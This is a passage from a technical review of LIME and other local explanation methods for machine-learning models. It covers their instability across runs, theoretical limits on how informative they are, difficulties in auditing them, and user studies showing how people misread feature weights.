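| 37.0 to 37.4 | 37.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Above 37.4 | 38.4 | +0.16 | +0.6 |

In the third row, the other three ranges also average 37.2 degrees, so the linear model's weight is exactly zero. Temperature affects this patient's score as much as anyone's, but it would not appear in the list. The zero is correct, but it means only that being in this range neither raises nor lowers the score compared with being in the other ranges.

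The tree's weights are worse. Patients with 37.6 and 39 degrees both get a weight of +0.6, although the tree returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The tree returns 0 for patients with 37.3 and 37.5 degrees, but their weights have opposite signs. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that explanations from the default code depend only on which ranges the input falls into, so they can change completely at a boundary. They also found that LIME produces misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into blocks, such as decision trees and random forests, which are among the most common models for tables.

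More copies do not remove these errors. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the surrogate generally gets the score of the explained input wrong even if the model is linear and the sample is very large. In the temperature example, the surrogate scores a patient whose temperature is 38.9 degrees as if it were 38.4, the average of the top range, so its score is 0.05 too low.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over two superpixels, each gets about 0.5, even if one of them contains only a tiny part of the shape. For a linear model, the weight of a superpixel is

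Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ)

where the sum runs over the superpixel's pixels, λᵤ is the model's coefficient for pixel u, ξᵤ is the pixel's value and ξ̄ᵤ is the value that LIME puts in its place. This is a sensible result, but it depends on the replacement. The default replacement, the superpixel's average colour, hardly changes a patch of clear blue sky. The sky's weight would then be close to zero even if the classifier relied on it.

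### Why two runs give different lists

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different lists. The weights stabilize as the number of copies grows, but the number required by Garreau and von Luxburg's proof rises steeply as features are added or the kernel narrows.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how much LIME's lists of top superpixels vary between runs. They ran LIME ten times, with different random seeds, on each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They then compared the 20 superpixels with the largest weights using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one. At a kernel width of 0.25, the index was only about 0.4, equivalent to two lists sharing about 11 of their 20 superpixels, even with more than 2,000 altered copies of the photograph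 per run.

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the proximity weights. With 20 superpixels, a typical copy lacks half of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ by their formula. A copy that lacks only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about two copies in 100,000 lack one or none. Nearly every copy therefore has almost no effect on the fit. The ridge penalty, which pulls all the surrogate's weights towards zero, then dominates, and random variation in the sampling determines which superpixels rank highest. Without the proximity weights, LIME was more stable at narrow widths.

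This calculation does not describe the released code well, because Tan and colleagues' formula measures distance by the number of missing superpixels. The code uses cosine distance, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe, so a copy missing half its superpixels keeps a weight of about 0.5. The default package may therefore be more stable than the calculation suggests, but its neighbourhood is much less local.

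Tan and colleagues found that LIME's altered copies of a photo lie far from the original, because replacing half the superpixels is a drastic change. Widening the kernel does not solve this, since proximity weights can discount distant copies but not add closer ones. The copies also all lie between the photo and its replacement image, so changing the replacement colour can change the explanation.

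GLIME changes how the copies are made. GLIME-Binomial draws copies in proportion to the proximity weight LIME would give them, then counts them all equally. It approaches the same explanation as LIME but needs far fewer copies. GLIME-Gauss adds a little random noise to the pixels and needs no replacement colour. Tan and colleagues report that both versions gave stable lists with 200 to 400 copies. GLIME's surrogates also fitted better than LIME's. At kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's R² was close to zero, meaning its surrogate was nearly constant.

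A stable explanation may still be wrong. By the formula in the paper, GLIME-Binomial at a width of 0.25 switches off a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. Almost all of a few hundred copies would be identical to the original photo, so repeated runs would agree without showing which superpixels matter. GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem by measuring something different, the model's response to slight noise rather than to the removal of a superpixel.

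Tan and colleagues review remedies that other researchers have tried. One replaces the random copies with similar records from the training data. It returns the same list every time, but the surrogate may not describe the model well near the input. Another uses a statistical test to decide how many copies are enough, which makes the lists more stable but takes much more computation.

None of these methods prevents two nearly identical inputs from getting different explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to approximating a complex function with a simpler surrogate and argues that no method can avoid it, which is too general. LIME's lists for two patients are identical, apart from sampling noise, if their values for each feature fall into the same range. And if the model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar patients, a correct explanation should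 change too.

### Different methods give different lists

Researchers can also explain one prediction with several methods and compare the results. Garreau and Mardaoui did this with LIME and integrated gradients. They summed the integrated gradients within each superpixel, then compared the two methods' top five superpixels on 1,000 images for each set of networks.

| Network | Images | Layers | Jaccard index, top five |
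|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Larger network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 159 | 0.35 |

Random choice would give about 0.05, so the methods clearly pick up something in common. But for InceptionV3 they shared only two or three of their top five superpixels on average. Superpixels that did not match were often close together in the picture. The overlap fell steadily as the models became more complex, although the networks differ in more than depth and the CIFAR-10 images are much smaller.

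*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites Krishna and colleagues (2024) and Bordt and colleagues (2022) for the broader finding that popular methods tend to give widely different results. This disagreement does not prove that any method is wrong, as the "not bad" example showed. But for someone who sees only one of the lists, the choice of method can decide which feature seems to matter most.

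Mathematical results also give reason to doubt that a list of weights can show how a model behaves. Günther and colleagues cite *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), in which Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties without restrictions on the model. In their own paper, revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask what, if anything, a reader can learn about a model from a local explanation.

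### When is an explanation informative?

Suppose a doctor knows only that a classifier belongs to some class of functions F, such as all linear functions or all decision trees. The doctor enters a patient x₀ and gets the score f(x₀). This rules out every function in F that would give the patient a different score. The functions that remain are

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The doctor then receives an explanation, E(f, x₀). Now only the functions that would also produce this explanation remain:

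F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, but such an explanation may still not be useful. A decision tree's score is constant within each block of inputs, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at this patient rules out trees with a boundary exactly there, but it does not help predict anyone else's score.

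An informative explanation must rule out some pattern of predictions. Draw n other patients at random. If some set of scores for them was possible before the explanation and is impossible after it, the explanation has narrowed what the model can do on that sample. Günther and colleagues call it informative if this happens with a probability above zero. In symbols, with S for the sample and |S for the functions' scores on it:

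Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

An explanation that merely repeats the score is perfectly faithful to the model, but it is not informative.

Body temperature again makes a small example. A patient with 38 degrees has a flu score of 0.6, and the explanation is the gradient. If the doctor knows that the score is linear in temperature, a gradient of +0.1 per degree settles everything. A patient with 39 degrees must score 0.7. But suppose the score is a straight line with tiny wiggles:

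f(x) = 0.6 + 0.1(x − 38) − 0.001 · sin(200(x − 38))

The wiggles never move the score by more than 0.001, so a patient with 39 degrees still scores about 0.7. At exactly 38 degrees, however, the line has a slope of +0.1 and the wiggle has a slope of −0.2, so the gradient is −0.1. This gradient is correct, but the doctor who relies on it would expect the patient with 39 degrees to score 0.5 instead of about 0.7.

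Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for linear functions but completely uninformative for linear functions with wiggles, however small. Knowing the gradient at x₀ rules out no combination of scores that other patients could have, because the function can reach that gradient by bending only in a tiny region around x₀ that contains none of them. Limiting how steep the function can be does not help, because the slope can still change abruptly. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope changes, because a different slope at x₀ then affects the scores of everyone nearby.

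The paper contains similar results for other methods, including counterfactual explanations, which give the user an input that receives a different classification.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited steepness | Functions with limited steepness and slowly changing slope |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
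| Anchor with precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Decision trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | Decision trees of any depth; continuous functions |

SHAP fails on deep trees even though it draws on inputs far from x₀, because its values depend only on the model's average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate each of the other patients in a tiny block and give them any score without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight blocks. If they are all used to fit a sample of patients, none can be adjusted to produce a particular set of SHAP values as well.

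The result for Anchors is awkward because Ribeiro and colleagues' method only requires a precision of 0.95. A rule with a precision of 1 guarantees the classification for everyone it covers, but at 0.95 any particular patient could be an exception. Similarly, the closest counterfactual guarantees that everyone nearer to x₀ has the same classification as x₀, but practical search methods cannot guarantee finding it.

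Collecting more explanations does not help either, because Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, as long as any anchors among them do not overlap. A doctor who reads five hundred lists chosen by submodular pick still could not rule out with certainty any pattern of scores for other patients.

These theorems do not treat LIME separately. Günther and colleagues describe it as a variant of the gradient, and say that many of their negative results carry over to any explanation that can be calculated from the raw gradient. LIME's weights can't quite be calculated that way, because they average over inputs some distance away. In the example with wiggles, LIME would average out the wiggles and show the score rising with temperature. Much the same argument still applies to LIME, however. For a table with continuous columns, it bases its weights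 on 5,000 queries. A sufficiently flexible function could return the same scores for those 5,000 altered patients while returning any scores at all for a sample of real ones.

How much this matters in practice depends on the definition. An explanation meets it by narrowing the possibilities for even a few patients, but only if the reader can rule some out with certainty. People usually reason from evidence that makes some possibilities less likely without excluding them. Training may also rarely produce functions that fluctuate exactly where it would mislead the reader. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work, and their theorems cover only tabular data, not text or images.

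Still, the results show that besides the weights, the reader needs to know how quickly the model's behaviour can change around the input. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanations include this information, such as the maximum depth of a tree or evidence that the gradient is stable near x₀. This would also make the choice of model matter more. LIME can be applied to any classifier, but its output supports firm conclusions only if the classifier is fairly simple.

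### Can an explanation show that a decision is wrong?

People may want to use an explanation to challenge a decision that affects them. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and LIME gives the size of the loan a positive weight, as if asking for more money had improved the applicant's chances. The applicant could reasonably object that a larger loan should be harder to get.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove how much this objection can show. If the applicant is right about loans and the surrogate fits the model well enough, the model must estimate the probability of repayment wrongly for some input close to the applicant's. But that input may describe somebody else, and the rejection may still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so a nearby error is a weak reason to overturn a decision.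 If the surrogate fits badly, the objection does not even establish that there is a nearby error. An anchor or a counterfactual that conflicts with common sense can show slightly more, namely that the model makes a wrong decision about some nearby input.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other evidence. An applicant could show that the bank has the wrong income on file and that the model would approve the loan with the correct one. They could also present relevant facts that the model never considered, or ask what equally good models would have decided. Suppose the bank trains ten models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and three of them approve the loan. Whether the correct decision is to approve or reject, at least three of the ten models are wrong, so a model picked at random from such a set has roughly a 30% chance or more of being wrong. LIME's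 weights for the model the bank used would not reveal this.

### Can outsiders check the explanations?

A bank or an employer may prefer explanations that make it look fair. Earlier research showed that providers can manipulate current explanation tools to produce the output they want. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, therefore asked whether a regulator or a group of users could detect false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they had received.

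They treat a local explanation as a region Rₓ around the input x and a simple classifier gₓ that should agree with the model f inside that region. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the two disagree:

L(x) = Pr( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ )

To estimate how faithful local explanations are to a model, an auditor needs to see several people who fall into the region that the same explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. An audit would be feasible if each explanation applied to one person in a hundred, but not if it applied to one in a billion.

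Regions can easily become that small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere can cover a large region, but because the spheres are curved, it will be wrong in at least a sixth of cases. A more accurate explanation can cover at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data.

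Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect LIME's explanations of images to have the same problem, because the surrogate for one photo would be of little use for almost all other natural photos. SHAP does not fit their definition because it specifies no region. Anchors can be auditable for tables with few columns, since the method favours rules with high coverage.

These limits apply to auditors who cannot choose their own queries. A hospital that runs the flu classifier can enter as many altered patient records as it likes and compare the classifier's outputs with the surrogate's. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outside auditors also need more access, for example to the model's parameters or training data. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model within their regions, and the explanations could still mislead people in other ways.

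### Exploration and debugging

Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. The early simulations with LIME support this view, since its lists helped identify the forest that relied on artificial words.

A developer can also test what a list suggests. If the patient ID keeps appearing near the top of LIME's lists for the flu classifier, the developer can remove that column, retrain the model and measure its accuracy on patients from another hospital. The weights don't have to be exact, because the developer will decide based on the new measurement. The loan applicant cannot retrain the model and may have only the list.

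## Do people read the output as it is meant?

A loan applicant who has only a list of weights can form a false belief by misreading what a weight means, even if the list matches the model. Several researchers have shown people real output and asked how they interpreted it. Most found that people often misread it, experts as well as beginners.

### First encounters with LIME's display

In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) interviewed six people about the display LIME's software produces for tabular data. It shows the probability of each class, a central chart of the most influential features with their weights, and a table of the features' values. The model being explained used a day's weather records from Australia to predict whether it would rain the next day. Three of the interviewees knew some machine learning, and none knew about explainable AI.

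At first, all six participants in Dieber and Kirrane's study were unsure what they were looking at. Everyone had trouble with the central chart because its numbers did not seem to add up. The three people without machine-learning knowledge struggled to connect the probabilities with the predicted class. The other three worked out that the feature chart had something to do with the probabilities. Only one participant could say that the numbers in the central chart accounted for the class. On a scale from 1 to 10, the six rated their ability to interpret the result at 3.66 on average. Dieber and Kirrane report a mean of 4.0 for those with machine-learning knowledge and 3.33 for the others, but the individual ratings they list average 3.67 in both groups.

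The interviewees were understandably puzzled that afternoon humidity had a weight of 0.31 towards rain when the total probability of rain was only 0.21. This is possible because a weight is a change in the surrogate's score, and other features can lower that score. For example, an intercept of 0.3, the humidity weight of 0.31 and other weights totalling −0.4 would give 0.21. Nobody could do this sum from the display, because it doesn't show the intercept and lists only the top features.

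Dieber and Kirrane misread the weights too. They call them "feature probabilities" and count as correct two interviewees who concluded that the numbers were probabilities because they lay between 0 and 1. Unlike a probability, a weight can be negative, but readers can't see this because the display draws a negative weight as a positive number on the other class's side.

The interviewers then explained each part of the display and the R² score, and showed a second example. The average rating rose to 7.66. Four people now understood the charts but still did not know where the class probabilities came from. Four people also noticed that R² was low and doubted the result, as users should when the fit is poor. A few minutes of instruction evidently helped, although the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood.

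Six interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If a third of newcomers misread some part of the display, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of six will do so. But when one person out of six answers correctly, the true share who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%, even if the six were a random sample, and these were all academics or students.

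*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) reports a similarly small pilot study, but with questions that had right answers. LIMEtree is a variant of LIME whose surrogate is a decision tree that covers several classes at once. Eight participants, six of them with a background in machine learning, looked at a photo divided into three superpixels with one object in each, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. They were asked whether one object's presence raised, lowered or did not affect the model's confidence in another. Each participant answered once with LIME's weights and once with a printed tree, in random order.

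All eight participants rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult, yet they answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree. Their answers had little in common with guesses they had made beforehand, so they were using the explanations. Sokol and Flach conclude that they were overconfident about LIME. That is plausible, but people can find a display easy without being sure of their answers, and the paper gives no raw scores. The weights themselves may also have caused some of the errors, because LIME averages over effects that depend on the other objects, while a full tree has a separate branch for each case.

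### Four ways to misread one line

In the flu example, the list contained the line "headache +0.3". A reader could draw several wrong conclusions from it.

| Wrong conclusion | Why it does not follow |
|---|---|
| A patient with a headache has a 30% chance of flu | The weight is a change in the model's score, not a probability |
| A headache raises the score of every patient | The weight describes this patient and altered copies of the same record |
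| A worse headache would raise the score further | The feature records only whether the patient has a headache |
| Headaches are a sign of flu | The weight describes the classifier, which may be wrong about flu |

Dieber and Kirrane's interviews contain the first mistake. Larger studies have examined versions of the other three.

### Taking a local weight for a general rule

People tend to believe they understand how a bicycle or crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion about a model. They ran one study with 40 people, mostly students, supervised by a moderator over video, and another with 107 crowd workers with university degrees.

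The participants acted as private lenders. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red cells raised the estimate above the average of 32% and blue cells lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed the size of its effect. For example, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate for one applicant by seven percentage points. Participants could load other requests and enter invented ones. They then wrote down how the model worked, predicted its output for new requests and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

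| Average rating after… | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting outputs for new requests | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups averaged fewer than three correct answers on the eight test questions. After seeing their results, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online participants lowered the confidence rating they had given after exploring the SHAP values. The online group ended up less confident than it had been before seeing any explanations.

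The final drop is weak evidence of an illusion, because anyone who learns that they failed most of a test is likely to lower their rating. The drop after writing is stronger evidence, because participants had not yet received any feedback. At that stage, 48% of the supervised participants lowered their rating, compared with only 25% of the online group, whose average change was not statistically significant. Online participants had spent less than four minutes exploring the SHAP values, compared with almost ten in the supervised group, and may not have thought hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding.

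Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, which shows how they arrived at their rules. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found an exception after loading more requests. Some remembered only part of a pattern, for instance that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Others assumed that a numeric feature's effect must keep the same direction as its value grows, and called the model illogical when the effect of the number of dependents changed direction. All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much.

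The task was to work out how the model behaved overall, so generalising was not in itself a mistake. Participants had difficulty judging which cases were typical, and neither SHAP values nor LIME weights contain information about that.

### Reading in information that is absent

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, distinguish between what an explanation states and what it leaves open. They gave 200 people in the United Kingdom, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation for models that estimate the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The study used only logistic regressions and small decision trees, so that the researchers could be sure the explanations were accurate and attribute any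 errors to how participants read them.

One of the explanations was a bar chart of feature importance for measurements such as glucose and body mass index. About 68% of participants correctly judged a statement that could be checked against the chart, such as that glucose was the most important factor. They also judged a statement such as "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk". The chart showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". Fewer than 39% chose it, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Participants who gave a definite answer were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

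A second chart showed how one person's prediction would change if two of the measurements changed. It was the easiest to read, and 85% of answers about the statement it settled were correct. But many participants inferred that the two measurements were the most important, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used.

By contrast, only 53% of participants understood what the counterfactual explanations stated, but 39% recognised what they left open, more than for any other kind of explanation. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to over-interpret, but their evidence comes mainly from the counterfactuals. The fourth explanation, a full description of the model, was the hardest to understand, yet participants did not over-interpret it significantly less than the two charts.

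Some participants may also have answered from general knowledge, since many people know that a high body mass index is linked to a higher risk of diabetes. That would still be a misreading, because the statement was about the model.

The sign of each LIME weight shows the direction of the feature's effect, but readers may make their own assumptions about what the output leaves out. For example, a short list of features does not show whether the omitted ones had no effect or only a smaller one.

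### Taking a fact about the model for a fact about the world

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how business researchers use LIME and SHAP to learn what drives customers. From more than 700 papers that cited either method, it identified 150 that had used one to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. One paper, for example, used SHAP values to determine what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan services accordingly.

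Ragodos and colleagues found three common kinds of claim: that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, and that certain features matter most. Each claim assumes that the model has learned the real relationship and that the explanation shows it in the expected form.

The second assumption can fail even in the simplest case. If a model is linear and its features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature is

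φ = a · (x − x̄)

where a is the model's coefficient, x is the feature's value and x̄ is its average. Suppose a hotel's model adds 0.5 points of satisfaction for each point of cleanliness, and the average cleanliness score is 8. A guest who gave the room a 6 has a SHAP value of 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 for cleanliness. This correctly states that the dirty room lowered the predicted satisfaction. A manager who takes the minus sign to mean that cleanliness puts guests off has it backwards.

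Ragodos and colleagues generated artificial data with known linear effects, trained black-box models on them and compared the explanations with the true effects. Neither LIME nor SHAP reliably recovered even the direction of the effects, including when the black box predicted well, and the results got worse as the number of features grew. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average helped (in the hotel example, this turns −1 back into 0.5), but none of the remedies they tried removed the problem. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

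Some of the 42% of papers that drew this kind of inference may still have reached true conclusions. But 109 of the 150 papers appeared in leading journals, so reviewers and editors apparently accepted the practice too.

### Associations that are accurate but odd

Sometimes a reader understands a weight correctly but still does not believe it. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers to tell five-star from one-star reviews on Amazon. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review, and in reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative one. Both associations held on new reviews, and the classifiers performed well on them.

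Qu and colleagues explain that buyers expect a car part to fit, so they mention fit mainly when it doesn't. The classifiers probably linked "problems" with satisfaction because satisfied customers write "no problems". The classifiers considered only single words and ignored very common ones, which usually include "no".

This misreading is hard to avoid, because an odd weight can also be a sign of a real fault. The patient ID in the flu example looked out of place and was a reason to reject the classifier. "Problems" looks just as suspicious, but the classifier is right to use it. A reader cannot tell the two apart from the weight alone, and people tend to supply their own reason instead. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews as if they had influenced the prediction. The participants made up explanations for why those words mattered.

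Qu and colleagues tested what would help by giving 300 crowd workers different combinations of three tools: a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word, examples of those reviews, and a list of typical phrases around the word. With only the pie chart, people could say which sentiment the word predicted, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. They did best with the pie chart plus either examples or phrases.

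The weights in this experiment were the coefficients of logistic regressions, so they described the whole model. LIME's users could face the same puzzle whenever such a word appears in a review. They would need information from outside the review, such as training examples, to resolve it. LIME cannot provide this because it has access only to the model's inputs and outputs.

### Do experts read the charts correctly?

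Data scientists use these tools most often. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show exactly what the model computes. All 11 received a printed tutorial.

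The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as careless data cleaning might do. This produced a conspicuous spike at 38 in the charts. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average | 4 |
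| One employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| 1994 data used for present-day predictions | 10 |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, a generous count because Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The two problems that most participants noticed required general knowledge of machine learning more than careful reading of a chart. Participants noticed the other four in 11 of 44 possible cases. Even so, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

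Some participants trusted the tools because other people did. One said that SHAP, as a publicly available tool, "must be doing something right". Another began to doubt how SHAP calculated its values, wanted to go back and check every answer, and eventually questioned whether the tool was useful at all.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who worked with machine learning and asked what the score axis on each chart stood for. For the charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% gave an accurate description and 16.4% a partly accurate one. Another 23.4% repeated the label on the axis, and 54.6% did not understand it. Many in this last group thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers. These figures may understate what people knew, because some may not have bothered to write a full answer in a survey that took 44 minutes.

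About half the respondents saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features appear the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others did, as they should have, but they rated the explanations no less reasonable. One of them, who had four years of experience, saw no warning signs. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of respondents rated the model highly for readiness to deploy.

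People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, answered more multiple-choice questions about the charts correctly and were less willing to deploy the model. People who were surer of their understanding also tended to read the charts more accurately. Users of the additive model did better than users of SHAP, but misreadings were common in both groups, so even experienced readers can misread a chart that represents the model exactly.

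Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested a program that lets people train and explain models without writing code. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used it to produce and analyse several kinds of explanation. All 20 succeeded with a global chart of feature importance, while Kernel SHAP had the lowest success rate, at 16 of 20. Both groups found the explanations useful, but the experts more often wanted further detail. Novices gave higher ratings overall, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082).

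It is hard to tell whether the novices found the explanations clear because they understood them or because they did not notice what was missing, as in Xuan and colleagues' experiment. Abarca and colleagues measured whether participants completed the tasks and how they rated the explanations, but did not separately test what participants believed the SHAP values meant.

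## Can people predict the model better after seeing explanations?

Researchers can test what people believe about a model by having them predict its output, either for a new input (forward simulation) or for an edited one (counterfactual simulation). They have done this with tables, text, images and time series. Explanations made people's predictions more accurate in some tests, usually by a modest amount, and made no detectable difference in others.

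### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Prediction tests are easy to design badly. For example, LIME's output includes the surrogate's prediction for the input it explains, which is usually close to the model's own, so participants who see the explanation can copy that prediction without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) made four design choices in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid this and similar problems.

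Hase and Bansal's participants studied explanations for one set of inputs and predicted the model's outputs for others. They also made predictions before seeing any explanations, as a baseline. The test inputs were balanced so that the model was right about half of them, so a participant who always gave the true label would score only about 50%. Participants had to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations apply to very few inputs would look better than it is.

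Other studies use easier tasks. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, report that LIME and SHAP greatly helped laypeople understand forecasts of a company's sales. They compared groups of 20 who saw LIME, SHAP or no explanation. However, they adapted a task in which people see the model's output and say whether they agree with it, so participants did not have to work out what the model would do. They considered a prediction test unreasonable because the output was a number with endless possible values.

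### LIME on tables and text

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, with about 81% accuracy. Another predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 83% accuracy.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one.

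Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three other methods. A prototype model classifies an input by its similarity to stored cases and shows the closest one. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the prediction. The last method combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

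| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
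| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME's gain of 11.25 points on tabular data (p = .014) and the prototype model's gain in the counterfactual test (p = .032). LIME's gain of 0.99 points on text could easily be due to chance.

The interval for LIME's benefit on tables runs from about 2 to 20 points, so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or large enough to remove two thirds of people's errors. On text, the interval runs from about −9 to +11 points, so LIME may help there too. The results do not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. The difference between the two estimates is about 10 points, with an interval from −3 to +23 if the estimates are independent.

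Testing ten combinations of method and data also makes a chance result more likely. If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent tests would reach p = .014 about 13% of the time. Oddly, the combined method hardly changed accuracy on tabular data, even though it included LIME's explanations. People may have had too much to read, or LIME's own result may have been partly due to chance.

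Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on both text (4.8) and tables (5.4), although it had barely changed accuracy on text. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

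LIME's weights can help people predict a model's output, as in one pair of film reviews. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the positive words, so someone who had seen the weights could expect the rating to stay positive, and it did. Among participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations, five out of six answered correctly, up from three.

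The other review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04 in absolute value and an intercept of 0.91, so the surrogate predicted a positive rating almost regardless of the words. Changing three of those words made the model's prediction negative, and the list gave no indication that this would happen. Only 7 of 13 answers across all methods were correct.

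### LIME against SHAP

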